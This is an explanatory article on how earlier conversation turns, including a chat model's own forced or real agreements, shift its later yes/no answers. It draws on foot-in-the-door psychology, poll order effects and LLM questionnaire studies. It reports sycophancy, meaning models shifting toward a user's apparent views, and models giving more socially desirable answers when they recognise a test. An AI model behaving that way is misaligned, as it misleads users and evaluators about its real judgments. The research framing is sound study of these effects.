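# How earlier turns in a conversation, including a chat model's own agreements, shift its later answers

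## The human effect and what a chat model reads

A chat model is a language model trained to hold a conversation: a person types a message, the model replies, and the exchange goes on in turns. Claude, from the company Anthropic, and the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT are familiar examples. Each reply depends on everything in the conversation up to that point, including what the model itself wrote earlier. Suppose a user asks such a model to answer yes or no to four statements, one message at a time:

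1. Animals can feel pain.
2. It is wrong to hurt an animal for no reason.
3. Many farms cause animals more pain than they need to.
4. Governments should tax meat so that fewer animals live on such farms.

Hardly anyone would reject the first statement, but people disagree about the last one, on the tax. By the time the model reaches it, the model has already said yes three times. If it says yes again, the user may wonder whether it would have done so had the tax come up alone in a new chat. If it wouldn't have, its own yeses may have changed its answer, but so may the earlier statements, which filled the conversation with talk of animal suffering, made it longer, and may have hinted at what the user wants to hear. Researchers call a shift toward the user's apparent views sycophancy.

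### How a transcript becomes an answer

Within a chat, the model's only memory is the text. The software around it keeps the transcript and feeds it all back to the model with every new message. Anthropic describes its interface for developers as stateless by default, so the developer sends the full history with each request and adds the reply to that history before sending the next message. OpenAI's *Conversation state* also describes each text-generation request as independent and stateless, though the company offers ways to manage the history for the developer.

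The transcript labels the person's messages "user" and the model's messages "assistant", and Anthropic trains its models on turns that alternate between the two. So when the meat tax comes up, the input consists of the first statement under the user label, the word "Yes" under the assistant label, two more such pairs, and then the fourth statement. Apart from its label, the model's earlier "Yes" is part of the input in the same way as the user's words.

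Whoever assembles the transcript can therefore also write the model's part. Anthropic's *Messages examples* tells developers that earlier assistant turns need not have come from Claude, while OpenAI presumes that anything under the assistant label is the model's own earlier output. An experimenter can use this to insert a yes or no that the model never gave, called a forced answer. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, built pairs of conversations this way. Both conversations in a pair contain the same first question, such as whether chess is a sport, and the same follow-up question about chess, but the model's first answer is "Yes" in one and "No" in the other. Armstrong checked that the two transcripts differed in exactly one token (a word or piece of a word that a model handles as a unit), so any difference in the second answer must come from that token.

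The effect of the inserted word shows up first in the model's probabilities. A language model of this kind defines a probability distribution over the next token given the preceding text (Kang, 2026, *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*). For a yes/no question, researchers compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" using the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of yes to the probability of no. Zero means that the two are equally likely, and a negative number means that no is more likely.

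Suppose the statement about the meat tax, presented on its own, gets a probability of 0.60 for yes and 0.40 for no. The odds of yes are 1.5, and their natural logarithm is 0.41. After three yeses, the same statement gets 0.80 and 0.20, so the odds are 4 and the log-odds are 1.39. The earlier turns have raised the log-odds by 0.98. A user might never notice, because software that always prints the more likely word would print "Yes" both times.

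Log-odds are useful when a probability is close to 0 or 1. If the model already gives a probability of 0.99 to answering yes to a statement, adding the same 0.98 to the log-odds raises that probability to about 0.996. The push is as strong as before, but a thousand sampled replies would contain only about six more yeses. An experiment that counts only the printed words will therefore tend to find no influence on near-certain answers, those to which the model gives almost all the probability, even where there is some.

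### Freedman and Fraser's two experiments

Salespeople have long believed that someone who agrees to a small request is more likely to agree to a larger one. The American psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser tested this idea in *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966) and named it foot-in-the-door.

In the first experiment, researchers telephoned 156 housewives in Palo Alto, California. The large request was to let five or six men into the woman's home for two hours to count and classify her household products. About 22% of the control group, which heard only this request, agreed. The other women had received a call three days earlier. In one group, the caller asked each woman to answer a few questions about the soaps she used, and those who agreed then answered them. Of this group, 52.8% later accepted the visit. In a second group, the caller asked for the same interview but, once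 a woman had agreed, said he was only lining up respondents, and 33.3% later accepted. A third group heard a description of the organisation and the survey but received no request. Of these women, 27.8% later accepted, which suggests that familiarity with the caller explains little of the rise.

In the second experiment, experimenters went door to door asking residents for permission to put a big, badly lettered safe-driving sign in the front yard, where it would hide much of the house. Fewer than 17% of the control group agreed. Two weeks earlier, other residents had been asked either to display a three-inch sign or to sign a petition, about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. A different experimenter, who did not know which small request they had received, made the large request. Among residents first asked to display the small safe-driving sign, 76% agreed, compared with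 47% to 48% in each of the other three groups. Even residents asked to sign the petition about California's beauty, which shared neither subject nor task with the yard sign, agreed at nearly three times the control group's rate. The groups were small, with 19 to 25 people each.

Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study* notes a detail that textbooks tend to omit: these percentages cover everyone who received the small request, whether or not they agreed to it. In the telephone experiment only about two thirds agreed, and none of those who refused the small request later accepted the large one. Counting everyone was right because people who agree to a soap interview are probably more obliging to begin with. Comparing only them with the control group would have credited the technique with a difference that already existed. Collecting only conversations in which a chat model happened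 to agree early on would introduce the same bias.

### Why people do it, and how reliably

Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who agree to something without being pressured come to see themselves as the kind of person who agrees to such things. Daryl Bem developed this idea into self-perception theory, which holds that people often infer their own attitudes from their behaviour, much as an observer would. The theory predicts that people paid for a first favour will infer nothing about their character from it, because the payment explains why they did it. Miron Zuckerman and two colleagues tested this in 1979 with a five-minute telephone discussion followed, two days later, by a request for a 25-minute interview. Among people who had done the discussion for nothing, 64.3% agreed to the interview, compared with 33.3% of those promised $1.50 and 45% of a control group. Burger and Caldwell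 (2003), in *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect*, also examined self-image. People who had received a dollar for signing a petition on homelessness were less likely than unpaid signers to see themselves as altruistic, and fewer of them agreed two days later to work on a food drive.

That is decent evidence for groups, but it looks weaker for individuals. In 1995, Donald Gorassini and James Olson measured self-image and later compliance in the same people. The first favour raised both on average, but the participants who had come to think of themselves as more altruistic were not the ones who agreed to the later request.

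A second explanation is that people simply like their next act to match their last one, without any change in self-image. Robert Cialdini and colleagues had participants fill in a scale measuring how much they cared about being consistent. Among high scorers, a short telephone survey raised the share who then agreed to a 50-item questionnaire from 50% to 66%. It did not raise agreement among low scorers, which was 71% without the short survey and 68% with it. Low scorers were already more willing, though, which left less room for a rise.

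Dissonance theory adds that people find conflicting beliefs about their past and present behaviour unpleasant, and say yes a second time to avoid the conflict. In the theory's best-known experiments, people write an essay against their own opinion, and their opinion moves toward the essay when they felt free to refuse. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis et al., 2024) repeated this in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants and found no significant difference in attitudes between people who freely chose to write the essay and people who had little choice. The experiment included no second request, so it doesn't test the foot-in-the-door effect itself, but it weakens one of the theories offered to explain it.

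The effect is also smaller than the 1966 figures suggest. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon, 1984) pooled the experiments then available and found a correlation of 0.17 between receiving the small request and agreeing to the large one, even under the best conditions. If half of all participants agreed to the large request, that would mean about 58% agreed after the small request and 42% without it. The effect appeared only when the topic was one that benefits others, and the delay between the requests made no difference. More effortful first requests did not produce more compliance later, contrary to self-perception theory, and the paper concluded that the theory was seriously flawed. *When Manipulation Backfires* (Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger, 1999) varied both the delay and the person asking, and found higher compliance in three of the four combinations.

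Attempts to repeat the household inventory experiment have mostly failed. Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski (2020), in *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, ran it in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and again in 2013, and it worked only in Ukraine in 2003. Compliance also fell over the decade, and a modest effect is hard to detect when few people would grant the request under any conditions. *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* contrasts the foot-in-the-door effect with "slacktivism", in which an easy first gesture makes people do less afterwards, and notes that studies have not consistently replicated the commitment effect. The door-in-the-face technique, in which a person refuses a large request and then receives a smaller one, has held up better in one respect, since SPSP's *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time* reports nearly the original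 pattern among 410 people on a Cologne campus.

None of these experiments quite resembles a run of yeses to short statements. The nearest human parallel is *Repeating "Yes" in a First Request and Compliance with a Later Request* (Guéguen, Joule and colleagues, 2013). A young woman stopped 90 men in the street in Brittany. A third of them heard eight questions about odd jobs that nearly everyone answers with yes, such as whether they had ever assembled a storage unit. Another third heard eight that nearly everyone answers with no, such as whether they had installed a solar water heater. She then asked all the men to take home a 45-question survey on food, and 83.3% of the yes group agreed, compared with 60% of the no group and 30% of the men who heard only this request. Answering questions at all therefore explains much of the increase, and saying yes seems to add something. But with 30 men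 in each group, the difference between the yes and no groups is only just statistically significant. The two groups also heard different questions, which reminded the yes group of jobs they had done and the no group of jobs they had not. Forcing a model's answer avoids this second problem, because the question stays the same and only the reply changes.

In two experiments, how quickly pigeons responded to an effortful second stimulus varied with how much effort they had spent on the first. The experimenters called this a foot-in-the-door-like effect and proposed that it comes from behavioural contrast, in which the response to a thing depends on how it compares with what came just before. This explanation requires no conflict of beliefs and no view of oneself. A pigeon's response time is very different from a person's agreement to a request, and the human effect may still have other causes,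 but the outward pattern can evidently arise without a self-image. *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025) reports humanlike patterns of cognitive consistency in OpenAI's model GPT-4o, and finds that free choice affects them. Likewise, these patterns describe the model's behaviour and cannot establish whether anything like a self produces it.

### What counts as the pattern in a model

A chat model shows the foot-in-the-door pattern when agreeing with earlier, easier statements or requests makes it more likely to agree with a later, related one than it would be in a fresh conversation. A researcher can put the same statements in separate chats, one after another in a single chat, or all together in one prompt, but only separate chats provide this baseline.

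The choice of baseline can change whether a technique appears to work. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested the reverse technique and found that a harmless earlier turn by itself lowered compliance in all the models tested. If the experimenters had compared their technique only with conversations that opened harmlessly, a return to the normal rate would have looked like a gain. They concluded that the comparison must be with the same request made with no earlier turns.

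Comparing a model's answer with the one it gives in a fresh chat measures the combined effect of the earlier statements, the model's replies and the added length. To isolate the effect of the replies, we have to keep the questions fixed and change only the answer. Armstrong takes the log-odds of a yes to the second question after a forced yes to the first, subtracts the log-odds after a forced no, and calls the difference the coupling. A positive coupling means that a yes to the second question is more likely after a yes to the first than after a no.

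The two measurements can disagree. Suppose that a model's log-odds of accepting the meat tax are 0.41 when the question is asked alone, 0.30 after a forced yes to the statement about farms, and −0.50 after a forced no. The coupling is 0.80, so the model's earlier answer clearly affects its later one. Yet the model is slightly less likely to accept the tax after saying yes than in a fresh chat, so there is no foot-in-the-door pattern. Forced answers also have a problem. If a model would never deny that animals feel pain, forcing it to say no creates a conversation that would not have arisen naturally.

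Freedman and Fraser studied compliance with requests, not agreement with statements like the four about animals. Accepting one statement can give a reason to accept the next. Someone who believes that farms cause needless pain has more reason to favour the tax than someone who denies it, so a sensible respondent would show some movement between the two answers. Granting a harmless request gives no comparable reason to grant a harmful one. The reasons for refusing also differ, since the housewives of Palo Alto stood to lose two hours and some privacy, while a chat model usually refuses because its training marks the request as objectionable. Agreement with a statement can be measured from the probabilities of two words, but compliance with a request depends on the content of the whole reply, and *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* used two other language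 models to judge every reply.

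## Asking alone, in sequence or in one block

The obvious experiment is to give the same model the four statements about animals in separate chats, then one after another in a single chat, then all in one message, and compare how often it accepts the meat tax. No published study appears to have done this, with these statements or with any other series that leads from an easy claim to a disputed one. The closest is a large survey experiment that used all three ways of asking but measured how well the answers matched real people's. Other researchers compared two of the three. Their results leave little doubt that the way of asking changes models' answers, though the direction of the change depends on the model and the subject.

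### The same four statements, asked three ways

In the single-item format, the researcher opens four new chats and puts one statement in each, for example "Answer yes or no: Animals can feel pain." Nothing carries over from one chat to another.

In the sequential format, the researcher sends the same four messages in one chat, from animal pain to the meat tax, and each reply stays in the chat history.

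In the block format, which survey researchers also call a battery, there is only one message:

> Answer yes or no to each of these statements.
> 1. Animals can feel pain.
> 2. It is wrong to hurt an animal for no reason.
> 3. Many farms cause animals more pain than they need to.
> 4. Governments should tax meat so that fewer animals live on such farms.

The model then writes four answers in a single reply, but it still writes the fourth with the first three in context.

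| Format | What the input contains when the model answers on the meat tax |
|---|---|
| Single-item | The statement about the tax |
| Sequential | Three earlier statements, the model's reply to each, and then the statement about the tax |
| Block | All four statements, followed by the model's first three answers |

When a paper describes asking questions "item by item", the questions may have been asked either alone or in sequence, so a reader has to check whether the earlier answers stayed in the conversation.

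### What the differences can separate

In the earlier example, the log-odds of accepting the tax rose by 0.98, from 0.41 in a fresh chat to 1.39 in a sequence. We need at least two more conversations to separate the effects of the conversation's length, the earlier statements and the model's own replies. One could open with three exchanges of the same length about gardening. Another could keep the three statements about animals but replace each of the model's yeses with a neutral word such as "Noted". If the log-odds were 0.50 after the gardening exchanges and 1.10 after the neutral replies, length would account for 0.09 of the rise, the statements about animals for 0.60, and the model's own yeses for 0.29, which is the own-answer effect. This division is approximate because "Noted" may have an influence of its own, but without such a control the whole 0.98 could be wrongly attributed to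 the model's agreements.

The evidence on the effect of conversation length alone is mixed. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models played patients and filled in a standard eating disorder questionnaire. Scores rose in four of the five models over a neutral dialogue of nine exchanges. Models in *Stable Personas* (2026) also played assigned characters. Their descriptions of themselves hardly changed between turn 6 and turn 18, with average changes of 0.20 points or less, but observer ratings of the most intense characters fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points over the same turns. So a model's answers about itself can stay the same while the rest of its writing changes. All these models were playing a role, so the changes may have come from the role growing stronger or weaker, which would not happen to a model answering as itself.

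The single-item baseline also helps avoid mistaking acquiescence for an effect of earlier turns. Acquiescence is survey researchers' term for some respondents' tendency to say yes to whatever they are asked. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for the size of this effect in people. A model with the same tendency would accept all four statements about animals in a single chat, and the transcript would look like a perfect foot-in-the-door pattern. The model would also accept all four in separate chats, which would show that the earlier turns had not changed its answers.

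In a block, unlike in a sequence, the model can read the later statements before it answers the earlier ones. This may affect even the fourth answer, on the meat tax, though no statement follows it, because the model gave its first three answers after reading about the tax. A model inclined to reject the tax might deny that farms cause needless pain so that its answers fit together. In a sequence, it would have answered the question about farms before it saw the one about the tax.

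The first statement on the list allows two checks without further testing. In a sequence, the model receives the same input for it as in a fresh chat, so any difference between the two answers must be due to chance. In a block, no answer comes before it, so any difference from the fresh chat must come from the other statements or from the request for a list. The second check is weaker for models that reason at length before replying, since they may reach all four answers before printing the first.

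### The one experiment with all three formats

Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025), in *QSTN*, present software for giving questionnaires to language models and use it to compare the three formats. They had each of 10 models answer as each of 7,530 people who had answered the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of American voters. Each of the 16 questions asked how warmly the person felt toward a group, on a scale from 0 to 100. With three runs in each format, this produced 10,843,200 answers.

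Kreutner and colleagues measured the match with the real respondents in two ways. The mean absolute error is the average gap, in points, between the model's answer and the answer of the person it was imitating. The Wasserstein distance compares whole groups, such as white conservative women. It is the average number of points by which the model's answers would have to move for their spread to match that of the group's real answers. Lower is better on both measures. Half of the ten models appear here:

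| Model | Error: single-item | Error: sequential | Error: block | Distance: single-item | Distance: sequential | Distance: block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17.87 | 18.23 | 17.67 | 14.73 | 14.18 | 13.56 |
| Qwen3-30B | 18.29 | 17.68 | 17.67 | 15.21 | 13.88 | 13.68 |
| Phi-4-mini | 21.23 | 20.98 | 19.72 | 14.56 | 11.69 | 12.21 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 19.94 | 20.96 | 21.92 | 16.39 | 16.48 | 17.62 |
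| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.69 | 30.89 | 30.22 | 27.52 | 18.66 | 18.15 |

The format made little practical difference for individual people in most models, but it mattered more for groups. Asking in a block brought Llama-3.3-70B about 8% closer to the human distribution than asking each question alone, and the sequential format beat the single-item format in nine of the ten models. The exception was Gemma-3-4B, which did best when each question was asked alone. Neither the sequential nor the block format was better overall, since each came closer to the human distribution in five models.

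The formats also differ greatly in input length and running time. For one imitated person, the block required 723 input tokens, separate questions required 4,288, and the sequence required 8,216. The sequence uses the most because the software resends the growing transcript with every question. The full run on Llama-3.3-70B took about an hour and a half in blocks and nine and a half hours in sequence. Kreutner and colleagues recommend the block as the default for questionnaires that come with a long description of a person, as long as researchers test it against the other formats for their own model and task.

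### A closer match is not a shift toward yes

These figures don't show whether earlier answers made later ones more favourable. If a real respondent rated a group 60, and the model rated it 50 in a fresh chat and 70 in a sequence, the error would be 10 points both times even though the rating rose by 20. A closer match doesn't show that ratings rose either, because ratings that were too warm get closer to the human ones by falling. The experiment's questions also didn't progress from easy to hard, and rating a group warmly is not the same as agreeing with a claim.

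A model can also have a low average error while giving much the same answer for everyone. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave models the Facebook posts of 125 people and asked them to complete a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person would. They compared one prompt containing all 60 items with 60 separate prompts. With separate prompts, GPT-4's scores for openness to experience were off by an average of 0.50 points on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from a large human sample. But its error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of people and about 1.1 for the least open quarter. Most of the 125 scored high on openness, so a model that tends to give high scores will look accurate on average.

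Neither format was consistently better in that study. In some cases, the model's answers depended more on the posts when the questions came in one block. Without any posts, Llama 3.1's error on agreeableness was 1.33 in the block format, and adding the posts cut it to 0.68. In separate prompts, GPT-4's error on the same trait fell only from 0.69 to 0.60. The gains varied by trait and model, and for some combinations the posts made the predictions worse. All four models are well behind current ones.

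Keeping the earlier answers doesn't guarantee a believable set of answers either. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey. When they asked each question independently, the models tended to pick whichever option was labeled "A". Once the researchers averaged over different orders of the options, models without chat training split their answers almost evenly among the options, whatever the question. The researchers then had the models fill in whole questionnaires in sequence, with a summary of the earlier answers included before each new question. A classifier trained to tell these questionnaires from real census records was right more than 90% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. Replacing the summary with the full questions and answers made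 no real difference.

This does not contradict *QSTN*, because the two studies tested different things. Kreutner and colleagues gave each model a description of a real person and tested which format came closest. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave no such description and tested whether the results could pass for human data at all. The preference for "A" still matters for any experiment on agreement. If "yes" is always the first option, a preference for the first option will look like a preference for "yes", so half the conversations should list "no" first.

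### Keeping or wiping the history

A cleaner comparison uses the same questions in the same order and changes only whether the model can see what came before. Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues made this comparison with ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini in *When AI Takes the Couch* (2026). In some sessions they questioned the model as a therapist would, and in others as an ordinary interviewer asking about its life. In half of the 200 sessions the transcript built up as usual, and in the other half each question went into a fresh chat. The models often described their training in terms of injury, mentioning punishment, shame and fear of replacement. The experimenters counted appearances of eleven such themes in each answer, and the coding was blind to the condition.

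Over whole sessions, the resets made little difference to the overall index of these themes. It was 96.4% as high with resets as with the history in place, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. The first answers, which had no history in either condition, contained an average of 2.33 themes in both. But over the course of the interview, the number of themes rose by 0.044 per turn with the history in place and fell by 0.037 per turn with resets.

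Each reset chat contained only one question, so the fall in those sessions cannot come from anything the model had said earlier. The later questions must have led to fewer of these themes. Compared with this baseline, the history added 0.081 per turn, nearly twice the rise of 0.044 seen in the ordinary sessions, where the change in questions offset part of its effect. By the eleventh question, which followed some changes of topic, the reset sessions had only 75.2% as many themes as the ordinary ones. Most of that gap came from ChatGPT and Grok, while Gemini's answers were rich in these themes with or without the history.

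So comparing session averages can miss an effect that grows with the turns. The interviews still don't show which part of the history caused the effect, because the full transcripts preserved both the model's accounts of itself and the interviewer's earlier questions.

Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Updates*, asked a model almost the same question twice. The model read about two patients and gave each a probability of receiving priority for treatment. Treatment had an 85% chance of success for patient A and 82.5% for patient B, with the same benefit if it worked. The model was then given the case again with one extra sentence describing a social difference, such as which patient was a primary caregiver. In one condition it could see its first answer, and in the other the second question came in a fresh chat.

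Four models and eight social differences gave 32 comparisons of how far the probability moved toward patient B. The two conditions differed significantly in 16 of them, where chance alone would produce one or two. In 11 the model moved further toward B with its first answer in view, and in 5 it moved further without it. GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini and Kimi K2.5, which accounted for 10 of the 11, tended to revise their allocation more when it was in view, whereas DeepSeek V4 Flash usually stuck to its earlier answer. In the experimenters' control runs, repeating the case word for word, or adding a sentence saying there was no further clinical information, produced no significant movement.

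Gibson and colleagues suspect that the models infer a purpose from the repetition. When someone repeats a question with one fact added, that fact is presumably meant to matter. In a fresh chat, the fact arrives with all the others, so nothing singles it out. This explanation is plausible, though the experiment does not test it directly. It would also apply to the statements about animals, since a model that reads about the meat tax after three statements on animal suffering has some reason to guess what the user is leading up to.

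### When the model's answers are the thing that changes

In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave a 120-item personality test to seven models, all from 2024 or earlier. Each item made a claim about the model, such as that it loved to daydream, and offered five replies from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate". They compared asking the items in separate chats with asking them in a single running conversation, and then altered the model's own answers.

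Keeping the conversation history usually made scores more consistent across repeated runs. When the experimenters reworded the options, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave the same score in all three runs on 11.67% of items in separate chats and on 70% in a running conversation. When they reordered the options, GPT-4-Turbo's share rose from 45% to 90.83%. But keeping the history made Llama-3.1-8B less consistent across different randomness settings, where its share fell from 40% to 24.17%, and made GPT-4-Turbo less consistent when the instructions changed.

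Sandhan and colleagues attribute the gain to in-context learning, in which a model treats earlier examples in its input as a pattern to continue. They tested this on GPT-3.5-Turbo by keeping only the most recent questions and answers in its input. The more they kept, the closer its scores came to those it gave with the full history. This consistency is weak evidence of how the model would answer if asked each question alone. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo, which gained so much in consistency, were also the models whose overall personality profiles moved furthest from those in separate chats.

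Larger models may benefit more from seeing the earlier turns. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) gave models personality questionnaires in many question orders, with and without the earlier turns. With the earlier turns included, answers varied less for models with more than 50 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) but much more for smaller models. A small model may therefore appear to drift over a sequence simply because its answers have become more erratic, so reports of such experiments should include the spread of the answers as well as their average.

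To see how much the model's own answers contributed, Sandhan and colleagues replaced every earlier answer in the history with the middle option, "neither accurate nor inaccurate", and kept the questions and the length the same. Without this change, the models chose the middle option on only two or three of the 120 items. With the forced answers, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo chose it about 30 to 35 times, while Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B switched to it completely.

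That is strong evidence of an own-answer effect, at least in these older models. It is less clear as evidence about agreement, because a long column of identical answers is an easy pattern to copy, and a model could continue it whatever the items' content. To test whether a model keeps to a position, an experiment would have to mix the wording so that the same view sometimes requires a yes and sometimes a no. The forced history was also extreme, because no model had answered anything like that on its own. An experiment that changes a single earlier answer, as Armstrong's coupling does, avoids both problems.

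### When the model recognises the questionnaire

Separately from any effect of earlier agreement, putting many questions in one prompt can increase social desirability bias. In people, this is the tendency to present themselves on personality tests as kinder and calmer than they are. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) varied the number of questions in each prompt from 1 to 20. The more questions GPT-4 received at once, the further its answers moved toward the socially approved end of each scale. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) puts the largest shift in that study at 1.2 standard deviations, enough to move an average person into roughly the top eighth of people.

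This is probably because the models recognise the test. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time from five randomly chosen questions. If recognition works the same way when the questions arrive one per turn, a model's answers would start to change around the fifth question. On a graph, that would look the same as a growing influence from the model's own earlier answers.

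O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, found the same tendency with medical questionnaires. Four OpenAI models answered as a random member of the public, receiving each questionnaire either one question per request or all in one block. In 14 of 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the block produced significantly more desirable answers. With the block, GPT-4o mini's average score fell from 15.80 to 7.65 on a 21-point anxiety scale and from 17.48 to 5.62 on a 27-point depression scale. The clearest exception was its alcohol use score, which rose from 2.47 to 5.16.

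O'Malley does not settle on one cause. The models may have realised that someone was assessing them, but the longer medical text could also have drawn them toward more clinical language, and the mixture of pleasant and unpleasant questions could have pulled their answers toward the middle of the scale. The design cannot separate these explanations. Because the study compared a block with single items, the difference also includes any effect of the answers the model had already written in the same reply.

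After their therapy questions, Khadangi and colleagues gave each model the same anxiety scale, either one question per turn or all at once. Earlier questions and answers were present in both formats. ChatGPT in its extended thinking mode scored 12 out of 21 when the questions came one at a time and 0 when given the whole scale. Gemini scored higher with the whole scale, rising from 15 to 19 in its Pro version and from 7 to 16 in its Fast version. ChatGPT often named the questionnaire when given all of it, which fits the idea that recognition produces healthier answers. But Gemini sometimes recognised it too, and its answers still indicated severe anxiety. The table of scores gives one value for each version and format, so some of these gaps may be ordinary variation between runs.

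Asking the anxiety questions in one block made the models report fewer symptoms, and so agree less. On a lifestyle questionnaire, the block made them report more healthy habits. In both cases the answers moved toward what is socially approved, whether that meant agreeing more or less. This effect can be mistaken for consistency with earlier answers. In the series about animals, yes is the kinder-sounding reply to all four statements, so a model that only gave socially approved answers would accept the tax, and so would one that kept to its earlier answers.

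A different series could separate the two. It might start with the claims that farmers deserve a decent living and that poor families need cheap food, and end with a proposal to relax the rules on how farmers keep their animals. Agreement with the earlier claims favours accepting the proposal, but a tendency to give answers that sound kind to animals favours rejecting it. If a model accepted the proposal more often in this series than in a fresh chat, social approval would be a poor explanation. The claims themselves might still have changed the answer by supplying good reasons for the proposal. Testing for that would require changing the model's earlier answers while leaving the claims in place.

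## How one earlier answer changes the next

A pollster can't write respondents' answers for them, but can change the order of the questions. In September 1997, the polling company Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether they generally thought that Bill Clinton, then president, was honest and trustworthy, and whether they thought the same of the vice president, Al Gore. Half of them heard the question about Clinton first, and the other half heard the one about Gore first. These are the shares who said yes:

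| | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |

A poll asked people whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest, asking some about Clinton first and others about Gore first. Gore led by 18 points in answers to the first question, but by only 3 points in answers to the second. Wang and Busemeyer (2013) recount in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* that David Moore, who reviewed several such cases, called this a consistency effect because the two ratings are closer together on the second question.

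### Which respondents change their answers

The table doesn't show that anyone was sticking to an earlier answer. People who had just called Gore honest may have felt that they should say the same of Clinton, or thinking about Gore may have made everyone a little kinder to Clinton, including those who had just called Gore dishonest. We have to split the respondents by their first answer to tell these explanations apart.

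Smith, in *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, compared question-order effects by respondents' earlier answers in ten examples from American surveys of the 1970s and 1980s. In eight, the effect occurred entirely or mainly among people who had given a particular answer to the earlier question. One example used two gloomy statements, that the lot of the average man is getting worse and that it is not fair to have a child. Among people who agreed with the first, 50.9% agreed with the second when it came immediately afterwards, but only 31.6% did when the two were far apart. Among people who disagreed with the first, the figures were 21.8% and 19.8%. This is about the closest human evidence to a foot-in-the-door pattern with statements instead of favours.

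Another of Smith's examples went the opposite way. Most Americans accepted abortion when there was a chance of a birth defect, and fewer accepted it for a wowho simply wanted no more children. Asking about birth defects first lowered support on the second question, whereas a foot-in-the-door effect would have raised it. Among people who accepted abortion for birth defects, 56.1% accepted it for a woman who wanted no more children when that question came second, compared with 69.2% when it came first. Among the roughly 100 people who rejected abortion even for birth defects, support was also about 13 points lower when the question came second. So the earlier question changed the later answer regardless of how people had answered it. Smith suggests that wanting no more children may sound like a weak reason next to a birth defect, or that people who hear the birth-defect question first realize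 that the other question excludes medical reasons. Support for the meat tax could fall in the same way if the question followed a statement as compelling as the one about hurting animals for no reason.

The same earlier questions can shift different people's answers in opposite directions. People generally expressed less confidence in major companies if they were first asked whether they agreed with six statements about alienation, such as that the rich get richer and the poor get poorer. But among those who rejected all six, 51.5% expressed a great deal of confidence after the statements, compared with 40.0% of those who rated the companies first. These groups had only 68 and 40 people. The largest drop, from 33.0% to 10.1%, occurred among people who agreed with exactly three of the six. Smith suspected that many of them were easier to sway because they had no settled opinion, but found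 only weak support for this in other data.

Even this way of splitting respondents has a weakness, because people who agree that life is getting worse differ in many other ways from people who don't. An experimenter can avoid this problem with a chat model by assigning its earlier answer at random, which a pollster can't do with people.

### The simplest model: repeating yourself

Before looking at what models do, it helps to know what plain repetition would look like. Kang sets out a simple version in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*. With probability *r*, the respondent repeats the previous answer, whatever the new question is. Otherwise, the respondent answers the new question as if nobody had asked anything before. If *p* is the chance of a yes when the question comes alone, then:

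- chance of yes after a yes = *r* + (1 − *r*) × *p*
- chance of yes after a no = (1 − *r*) × *p*

If *r* = 0.3 and *p* = 0.5, the chance of a yes after a yes is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, and the chance of a yes after a no is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The log-odds are 0.62 and −0.62, and the coupling is the difference between them, about 1.24. This respondent also shows the foot-in-the-door pattern, since saying yes to the first question raises the chance of a yes to the second from 0.50 to 0.65.

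The gap between the two chances equals *r*, here 0.30, whatever the value of *p*, but the coupling depends on *p*. If the respondent would accept the second statement 99 times out of 100 on its own, the chances become 0.993 and 0.693, and the coupling rises to 4.14. A respondent who works this way would therefore deny an almost certain statement about three times in ten, merely because the previous answer was no. This behavior is strange, and we can check whether real models show it.

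Someone could also repeat one answer more often than the other. Suppose they repeat a yes 40% of the time but a no only 10% of the time, and otherwise accept the second statement half the time. A yes then raises the chance that they accept the second statement to 0.70, while a no lowers it only to 0.45. The coupling falls to 1.05, even though the foot-in-the-door effect grows from 15 points to 20.

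For the Gallup poll, the model with *r* set to 0.4 predicts that 57.2% would trust Clinton and 60.8% would trust Gore when each came second. Both predictions are within a point of the real figures. But the model also predicts that 30% of people would give different answers about the two men, and only about 22% did. This is probably because it treats a fresh second answer as unrelated to the first, while people who trusted Clinton were already more inclined to trust Gore, for instance because both were Democrats. The model also does poorly across many polls, where it predicts larger order effects when the two questions' standalone ratings differ more. Kang cites earlier work on human survey data that found a correlation of only 0.04 between the size of the order effect and that difference in ratings.

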